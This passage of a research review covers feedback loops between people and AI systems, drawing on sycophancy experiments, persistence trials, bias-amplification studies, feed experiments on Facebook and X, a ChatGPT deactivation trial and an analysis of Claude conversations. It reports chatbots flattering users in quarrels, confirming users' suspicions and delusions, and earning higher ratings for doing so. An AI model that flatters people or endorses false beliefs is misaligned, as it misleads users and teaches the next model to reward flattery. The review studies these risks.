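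For the same reason, the experiments don't settle whether people grow surer of an opinion when an AI repeats it. Qiu and colleagues' model and Tomašev and colleagues' model differ on this point. Participants whose chatbot repeated their side of the story ended up surer of it than participants whose chatbot condemned it, but testing whether the repetition itself made anyone surer would require a third group that talked to no chatbot.

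It is also unclear how often the flattery was wrong in the live chats, because nobody judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, as the forum had for the imagined ones. Some of the people who refused to apologise may have been in the right.

The results on trust, which the preprint reports for the first imagined quarrel and the live chat, matter more for the feedback loop. In both, people who got the flattering AI rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and its morals 6% to 9% more. Training a model on ratings like these would reward flattery. The gap might be smaller against a tactful, honest chatbot, because the flattered participants could at most compare the answers with what they expected from a chatbot, and the other group had just been told that they had behaved immorally.

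Users seem unlikely to notice the problem. The preprint reports that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment, flattery had a larger effect on participants who thought their adviser was more objective.

Participants reacted in much the same way to warm and machine-like replies, and believing that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no significant difference. AI wrote all the replies, and the flattering ones in the imagined quarrels came from a version of GPT-4o that predates the 2025 update notorious for flattery.

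### Giving up after the chatbot has gone

A chatbot can influence people by doing their work for them, even if it tells them nothing false or flattering. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised trials of what happens when the help stops. The researchers recruited 1,222 people and analysed the results of 1,058.

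In the first trial, participants had 15 fraction problems to solve. One group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every solution in advance, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. After the 12th problem, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers counted skipping as a sign of giving up.

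The second trial repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table compares the groups on the last three problems. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group and control group | Skipped: AI group and control group |
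|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% and 11% (d = 0.27) |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% and 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% and 7% (d = 0.10, not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% and 1% (d = 0.42) |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still get the answers from GPT-5 and stay in the trial. Counting all exclusions, the control group lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group lost 6 of its 191. The people left in the control group were therefore likely to be better at fractions than those left in the AI group.

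In the second trial, the researchers screened people with three easy problems that everyone did alone. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away at the same moment, in case the change of screen alone discouraged people. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer significant. This was the largest trial and the better of the two trials that used fractions, so 6 points is the more trustworthy figure.

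The evidence that people gave up more often is weaker than the evidence that they solved fewer problems. All three trials found a significant drop in problems solved, but skipping rose significantly in only two, one of which had the flawed screening. The reading trial is stronger on this point, but it was the smallest and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

A lower score could reflect missed practice rather than harm to anyone's ability from the AI. The control group had just worked through a dozen or so problems, and people improve at fractions with practice. Someone who copied the answers missed that practice, as he would have with an answer sheet.

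How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, against 77% in the control group, although both groups had worked without AI. The most likely reason is that more motivated or more able people turned down the help, even though the groups' scores on the three easy problems had not differed significantly.

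Liu and colleagues suggest how the effect could build up. Once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than before, so they ask the AI again and get even more used to quick answers. That would be an amplifying loop within one person. The trials can't show this, because each took only 13 to 15 minutes and the test came immediately after the help ended. Some of the skipping may have come from annoyance at losing a useful tool, which might have passed by the next day.

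### From people to an AI and back to people

The psychologists Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied both halves of the loop together in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their experiments included 1,401 people in total, but the groups in the main chain had only 50 people each.

Each person in the first group looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces in it were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces were sadder in exactly half of the sets, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a bias of about 3 points.

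The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were again sadder. The network answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time, so its bias was about five times that of the people whose answers it had learned from.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable, with people having judged only 63% of the sets correctly. When examples are a poor guide to the right answer, a program can match more of them by favoring the more common answer. Suppose the answers are random except that 53% are "sad". A program that outputs "sad" 53% of the time will match 50.2% of them (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always outputs "sad" will match 53%.

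Glickman and Sharot tested this case, and the network output "sad" every time. When they instead trained it on correct answers, with just enough of them switched to create a 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. Inconsistent raters, like those in the kidney experiment, could therefore make a system more biased as well as less accurate.

Next, 50 new people did the task. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, so they had essentially no bias. They then judged 300 more sets. For each, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 32.72% of the time.

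People's first answer to each set is the more important measure, because they gave it before seeing the network's answer and so could not have copied it. Over the 300 sets, 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad". The share rose from 50.72% in the first 50 sets to 61.44% in the last 50, by which point people had taken on about three quarters of the network's bias.

The first group had a bias of 3.08 points, while the new group's bias averaged 6.3 points over the session and reached 11.44 by the end. If we treat the ratio of the new group's bias to the first group's as a loop gain, it is about 2 on average and nearly 4 at the end. Both estimates are rough because the first group was small, and its true bias could plausibly have been between about 1 and 6 points.

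The first group's bias also faded without any correction from an AI, from 6.72 points in the first quarter of their trials to 1.87 points in the rest. The network learned from all their answers, including the early ones, so it helped to bring back a mistake that people had mostly stopped making.

### Is it the AI or the label?

People also pick up one another's mistakes, so Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain without an AI. In place of the network, 50 people watched 100 sets of faces with the first group's answers, and then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people then did the task while seeing those answers. Their own "more sad" answers rose only from 50.6% to 51.45%, which could easily be chance.

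The two chains differed both in the answers people saw and in where people thought the answers came from. To separate these two differences, the researchers ran two more groups of 50 and misled them about the source.

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed their answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
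| AI | A person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points, not significant | 11% |

The label had a large effect on whether people changed an answer after a disagreement. They changed about a third of their answers when they thought an AI disagreed with them, even if the supposed AI's answers came from people. The bias they learned over the session depended on both the label and the answers they saw. The network's answers were more biased than people's, and probably more consistent, which would have made the bias easier to learn.

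This seems to conflict with the sycophancy experiments, where calling the adviser human or AI made no significant difference. The results may differ because people could reasonably expect a computer to be better at averaging 12 faces in half a second, whereas they can judge advice about a quarrel by its content. Knowing that they were dealing with an AI did not protect people from its influence in either study.

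### Accurate AI improves people's judgement

If people can learn an AI's mistakes, they should also be able to learn from an accurate one. Glickman and Sharot tested this with 120 people who watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. Each participant did 30 trials with each of three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors. Participants again gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

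With the accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.03 points to 13.48. With the biased one, their tendency to overestimate rose from 0.62 points to 2.66. The effects were larger in follow-up experiments, where each group of 50 people worked with only one algorithm, and for longer. The accurate algorithm reduced errors by 3.55 points, and the biased one raised estimates by 5.03 points, about a fifth of its own bias. That share is much smaller than with the faces, so the size of the influence depends on the task.

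The accurate algorithm repeatedly showed people the right answer and they learned from it, which is one direction of two-way error correction. The researchers knew which algorithm was accurate because they had written all three. Outside the experiment, people would need another way to find out, and their own impressions may not be enough. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. A company that surveyed its users about how its product had changed them might therefore hear mostly about the improvements.

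Another experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. In the United States, men of any race hold 44.3% of these jobs. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, which showed a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and black. They picked the white man 32.36% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.20% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.42% to 27.28%.

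Participants saw the images for a second and a half at a time, about as long as people look at a picture while scrolling on a phone. But they chose the faces soon after seeing dozens of pictures on exactly that subject, which rarely happens on a phone. The experiment also tested only the AI's effect on people, because nobody trained Stable Diffusion on the participants' choices.

### The missing second trip

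In the chain with the faces, nobody trained a second network on the answers of the people the first network had changed. If a second network had again enlarged the bias in its data fivefold, it would have answered "more sad" about 81% of the time. People might have learned a still larger bias from it, or they might have noticed that it called obviously happy faces sad and started to ignore it. Whether the bias keeps growing depends on how people would react, and a single trip round the loop can't show that.

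Williams and colleagues retrained their chatbot over many rounds, but their simulated users had fixed tastes, so a user who received months of encouragement would have rated the next reply just as before. The other experiment has the opposite gap, because it let people change but kept the AI fixed.

A company's training data would also come partly from people who had never used its system. Suppose the gain is 2 when everyone who supplies the data has used the previous version. If only a third of them had used it and the rest were unaffected, the gain would be about 0.7 and the bias would fade. The laboratory figures are therefore closer to those for an AI system that reaches everybody than to those for a new one.

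The short length of the experiments is harder to allow for. The sycophancy surveys took 12 to 20 minutes and the persistence trials no more than about 15. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the bias they produced would last. In a session that short, nobody gets bored with flattery, talks the quarrel over with a friend or finds out that the advice was bad. Any of these might weaken the AI's influence, while months of daily use might strengthen it.

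## Field experiments that changed or removed the AI

Studies that compare heavy and light users of an AI system cover a longer period than a laboratory session, but the two groups may have differed before they started using it. For example, some people may talk to a chatbot because they were already lonely. Field experiments avoid this problem by changing or removing the AI for a random half of a group of real users of a product. With enough people, the two halves start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the change.

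These experiments usually measure how the system influences people, but not how those people then influence the system. A platform's algorithm learns from millions of people, so it barely changes if a few thousand of them behave differently for a month. Observing both effects requires a case where a company changed its system for everyone, and the best-documented one is a change to Facebook's feed.

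### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook makes nearly all its money by selling its users' attention to advertisers, so it closely tracks engagement, meaning actions such as commenting on and sharing posts. Engagement fell through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family. He said this would be better for people than passively watching videos. Internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) give the fall in engagement as another motive.

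Facebook measured success with a system that gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before multipliers, ten significant comments earned 300 points, even if they were furious, which was more than 200 likes earned.

Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. In the Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, editors and managers in six European countries said that frequent algorithm changes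 frustrated them, but their organisations still concentrated their social media efforts on Facebook.

This is nearly the whole feedback loop. The algorithm promoted posts based on users' comments, parties and publishers changed what they posted in response, and users then commented on the new posts. But the evidence is testimony, and some of the people who gave it had a grievance. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. There was also no comparable group of Polish parties still subject to the old algorithm. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

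In surveys during the summer of 2018, many Facebook users said that their feeds had got worse. The company's data scientists later proposed to stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and in spring 2020 Facebook did so for civic and health posts. The "meaningful social interactions" score had caused the problem, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the fix if it materially lowered that score. In 2021 Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents that news became less visible on the site over the following years.

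### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also change a feed without the company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered posts on X (formerly Twitter) as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

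The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. After three normal days, the extension either pushed hostile posts far down people's feeds or added extra ones for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. That is a lot for one week, but the estimates are rough, and the warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

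One treatment removed 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen and the other added only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. Perhaps people's feelings worsen more easily than they improve. The estimates are so uncertain, though, that the similar effect sizes could also be due to chance.

Neither treatment significantly changed how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. X could therefore probably show fewer hostile posts without losing much business, but an algorithm trained on engagement would get almost no signal that it had changed how its users felt about their neighbours. The researchers measured those feelings the day after the experiment but not later, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

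### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. The researchers asked participants which feed they already used, then paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 Americans finished the study.

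This gave two experiments. In one, some people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on. In the other, some people who had been using the algorithmic feed switched it off. The table shows how the people who switched in each experiment differed afterwards from those who kept their original feed, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched on (1,206 people compared) | Switched off (3,759 people compared) |
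|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Think the criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Do not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. When the researchers combined every question about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second comparison involved three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a significant effect. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change in either direction.

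This probably happened because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and would still be following them if they switched back. A comparison of the chronological feeds people would have seen at the end of the study found 60% more posts by conservative accounts for those who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm. For these users, the feedback loop was complete within a single account, because the feed changed whom they followed and this in turn changed the feed.

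The study's weak point is that nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. The asymmetry comes from comparing two different groups, one of which had deliberately avoided the default. Chronological users were older and better educated, for example. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who want more control over what they read might also react differently to an algorithm, and the researchers concede that they can't rule this out. A direct test would give chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks, then take it away and keep asking them about Trump and Ukraine.

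If the asymmetry is real, switching the algorithm off corrects less than it seems to, because it prevents further influence but leaves the influence the algorithm has already had. To undo that influence, X would also have to show people which accounts they had followed because of its recommendations and offer to remove them. A company that tested its algorithm for political influence by switching it off for a random sample of users would find no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never had one.

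### The 2020 election studies

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already run that kind of check during the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting users of both platforms to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time there, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Another experiment cut out reshared posts, and that didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

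The third experiment dealt with echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) spent three months showing people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what the treated users saw, against 54% in the control group. Among 23,377 participants, the researchers found no effect on eight measures that included hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims, and they could rule out any effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say on the analysis plan.

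These large, careful experiments weaken the case that algorithms cause polarisation, but all three took something away from people who had already been using the platforms. The simplest explanation for the results is that feeds have little influence on political attitudes, but the results would look the same if a feed's influence lasted after the feed changed. Telling the two apart requires giving the algorithm, or more like-minded posts, to people who haven't had them. Researchers are understandably reluctant to do this. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded posts instead of adding more partly because it raised fewer ethical concerns.

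The Facebook and X results also conflict less than they appear to. The effect of switching on X's algorithm, 0.12 standard deviations, is about the smallest effect the echo chamber experiment could rule out. The experiments also covered different platforms and years. An algorithm that promotes one side's posts, as X's did in 2023, may shift opinion more than one that shows each side its own posts.

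In the echo chamber experiment, people who saw fewer like-minded posts engaged with a larger share of the ones that remained. A ranking algorithm trained on that engagement would tend to rank like-minded posts higher. The researchers kept the treatment in place for three months, so the algorithm couldn't undo it. If a company made the same change once and then kept training its algorithm for engagement, its feeds might drift back toward like-minded posts.

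Leaving the platform seems to do more than changing the feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In a similar 2020 experiment, people who left reported less support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave also stop seeing the accounts they followed, so these results fit the explanation for X's asymmetry. But leaving also removes everything else about Facebook, so the results fit many other explanations too.

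### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up all AI assistants. About half, chosen at random, did so for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The one-day group made the comparison fairer than a group that gave up nothing would have, because all participants had agreed to abstain and had done so for some time.

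Few of these people used ChatGPT for companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tested whether using ChatGPT mainly for productivity also affects people's social lives.

The table shows the effects of two weeks without AI compared with one day without it. The effects are in standard deviations, like Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

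| Outcome | Effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of social interactions per day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap widened significantly over the two weeks |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | Yes |

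Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. In written answers, 42% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks described their social interactions as better, 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% described them as worse or mixed. About 8% mentioned asking other people for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot, such as asking their family for recipes. Such a request may lead to a long conversation with a relative that would not have happened if the person had asked ChatGPT.

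The drop in loneliness is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had gone two weeks without AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The true effect may be even smaller. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. Surveying everyone repeatedly made their estimate more precise, but when an experiment is too small to reliably detect an effect, statistically significant results tend to be overestimates. For comparison, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an average gain in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations across several experiments with deactivating Facebook. Zhao and colleagues would probably have missed a gain of that size.

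Participants also rated their own loneliness, and they knew whether they had spent two weeks without AI. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or wanted to feel that the effort had been worth it. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did, but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. People may have cut down on other assistants, or they may have misjudged their own use. If they misjudged their chatbot use, which is easier to count than loneliness, they could have misjudged how lonely they felt too.

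Uneven dropout adds some doubt. In the one-day group, 26% of people left before the end, compared with 14% in the 14-day group. The difference in bonuses may explain this, since the one-day group could earn $5.71 and the 14-day group $80. If the people who left the one-day group mostly had busy social lives, comparison with those who remained would make abstaining look better than it was. The researchers reweighted the results to account for dropout and report effects of similar size.

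The sample probably leaves out the people who depend most on AI. Participants had to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, and anyone who needed ChatGPT for work or could not bear two weeks without it would probably have refused. Those people might have gained more from a break, or found it much harder. Loneliness fell more among participants who had held an account for longer, but the drop did not depend on how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. This suggests an influence that builds up slowly, although early sign-up was not random.

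### How much of the influence reverses

The experiments had mixed results. When researchers moved hostile posts up or down in people's feeds, feelings towards the other party worsened or improved within a week. People became less lonely within two weeks of giving up AI. But opinions on Trump and Ukraine did not shift back when people switched off X's algorithm.

None of the experiments measured people before they first used AI, so none can show a complete return to an earlier state. Zhao and colleagues, for example, don't know how lonely their participants were before they started using ChatGPT. Giving up AI may have undone some of the harm it caused, or it may have sent people back to their friends for a while, as giving up television might. A proper test of reversal would measure people before they start using a system, while they use it and after they stop. Such a test is getting harder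 to run as more people have already used AI assistants.

Lasting effects can also be good for people. If the follow-up result is right, a two-week break was still making the people who took it less lonely two weeks after it ended. They also reported feeling more competent and autonomous than the one-day group, though they had not at the end of the break. Perhaps they had got back into the habit of asking other people things, just as X's users had picked up the habit of reading certain activists. Whether an AI's influence lasts may depend less on the AI than on whether the influence has changed something that remains without the AI, such as a list of accounts, a routine or a friendship.

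### When one person leaves

Suppose a feed raises each user's hostility by 1 point directly, and by another 3 points through friends, newspapers and politicians who also use it. Someone who quits can lose at most 1 of those 4 points, because everyone around them is still on the feed. An experiment that compared people who quit with people who stayed would therefore measure an effect of at most 1 point. If everybody quit, all 4 points might eventually disappear.

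Effects through other people can be larger than direct ones. Before the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers randomised messages on Facebook that encouraged 61 million users to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because their close friends had received one. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

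Facebook's 2018 change may have worked in a similar way. In the working paper *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) estimates that the change more than doubled the network's tendency to pass posts between people with similar politics. Users then became more likely to reshare news that suited their side, even after accounting for what they saw. Shaw attributes this to a change in their audience rather than in their beliefs. Someone who shares a partisan article with people who mostly agree can expect approval and little correction. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed how people shared news in early 2018, which is hard to be sure of. If it is right, the 2020 experiments on individual users could not have detected this effect, because changing what one user sees does not change the audience for her posts.

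The same problem affects the ChatGPT experiment, but the bias could go either way. The participants could turn to friends and colleagues who were still willing to answer questions. If everyone had given up AI at once, those friends and colleagues would have needed help too, and people might have spent even more time together. But if everyone uses AI for ten years, someone who then gives it up may spend less time with other people than the participants did, because her colleagues no longer expect questions and her sister gets recipes from a chatbot.

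Researchers could learn more by randomising whole offices, schools or towns, so that people who give up an AI system do so together with the people they know. Even these experiments would miss some of the AI system's influence. A Polish party, for example, writes the same posts for every town, so it would keep writing negative ones as long as they worked in the rest of the country.

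## Records of how people use chatbots

The field experiments lasted no more than three months, and most of them depended on volunteers. Companies and researchers also have records of what people did outside experiments, such as chatbot conversations, podcasts and answers to maths problems. These records cover far more people and sometimes many years.

The weakness of these records is that nobody chose at random who would use AI. A before-and-after comparison can show that people's behaviour changed around the time a chatbot came out, but other things may have changed then too. Researchers partly address this problem by comparing something the chatbot should have affected with something similar that it should not have. How far to trust the result depends mostly on how good that comparison is.

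### The range of topics after a new version

According to Qiu and colleagues' theorem, people and an AI that trust each other too much can lock in a false belief. To look for early signs of this in real use, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website offering access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the models and their users reinforce one another's ideas, the range of ideas in users' messages should narrow, and it should narrow faster each time a version trained on newer human data replaces the old one.

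To measure that range, the researchers had a language model extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. They arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches and broad groups nearer the trunk. Most of their tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden. They then drew pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both:

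diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of tree / size of smallest shared branch]) / log(size of tree)

Diversity is 1 if every pair of concepts shares only the trunk, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of a thousand concepts.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. If one concept makes up a tenth of all mentions in that tree and the rest are unrelated, one pair in a hundred matches exactly, which is enough to lower diversity from 1 to 0.33. A war or an election that many users asked about could therefore look like a sharp drop in the range of their ideas.

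To separate the effect of new versions from such events, the researchers used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in a trend's slope. Most other influences on users' messages change gradually, so a sudden change in slope on the day the website switched versions suggests that the switch caused it.

Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The slope turned significantly downwards at all three version switches with usable data (the GPT-4 records have a four-month gap). But when the researchers tested the last GPT-3.5 switch with six versions of the measure, only two showed a significant downturn.

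The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to see whether the same person's messages stayed less diverse after each switch. All six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed significance. Because all six measures use the same messages, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

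Another possible explanation is that different people or different tasks moved to each model. If users took open-ended discussions to GPT-3.5 and narrow tasks to GPT-4, diversity would rise for one and fall for the other without anyone's ideas changing. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large differences in value-laden concepts, but their evidence is weakest when they follow the same users, which is the best way to check.

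A new version can also change the messages users send for reasons unrelated to its having absorbed their beliefs. If it refuses more political questions or handles long documents better, users' messages will change on the day it's released. Researchers using the kink design can't distinguish these changes from the effects of the feedback loop.

The measure also mostly captures which subjects people mention, not their opinions on them. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both mention it, and a group could lock in one set of opinions while discussing as many subjects as ever. The WildChat results are reasonable evidence that new versions change what people write to chatbots, but only weak evidence of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

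### When users hand over their judgement

A chatbot's replies give more direct evidence of its influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a conversation rarely shows what the user later believed or did.

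One Claude model removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as requests for help with code, and another rated the rest. No person read the conversations. The approximate rates in the table come from Anthropic's published summary.

| Risk | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
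| Value judgements that are not the user's own | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to Claude | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

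These rates are rough. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is an easy test with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A program that rated everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

In most of these conversations, users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, what to do or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the answer. Claude didn't push its views on them. In conversations involving false beliefs, the user typically described a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Most of these conversations escalated, while those about value judgements or actions mostly stayed at the same level.

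That escalation is an amplifying loop inside a single conversation. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, reproduced it in 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But the simulated users were language models instructed to be more or less paranoid, so the simulation is better evidence of how chatbots react than of how people do.

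Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in about 1 in 5,600, that users had done things they regretted. Some users had sent relatives or romantic partners messages that Claude had drafted, and later told it things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

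### Why the ratings matter for the next model

Claude's users can give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. The pattern was similar across topics, so it isn't just because people rate personal advice more generously than code.

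The influence could directly affect the next round of training through these ratings, because a company that trains on them rewards the next chatbot for confirming users' suspicions. Dohnány and colleagues attribute the ratings to confirmation bias, people's tendency to prefer information that supports what they already believe.

Users' ratings reflected some mistakes but not others. The share of thumbs up was below average when users seemed to regret an action or a value judgement, but above average when they had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, presumably because they still thought Claude had been right. Many people also rate a response before they can know how the advice will turn out.

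How much users' preference for disempowering answers affects the next model depends on how the company trains it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a model that predicts people's ratings) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets, which imitates stronger training. The share of disempowering answers barely changed, so this preference model neither clearly passed on users' preference for them nor corrected it. But the prompts were artificial, and the AI model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

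The thumbs data also can't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Cheng and colleagues' laboratory experiments partly address this by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a critical chatbot, and their results agree with the thumbs data.

Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued for months. People also talked to Claude more about risky topics, though moderate or severe potential became more common within those topics too.

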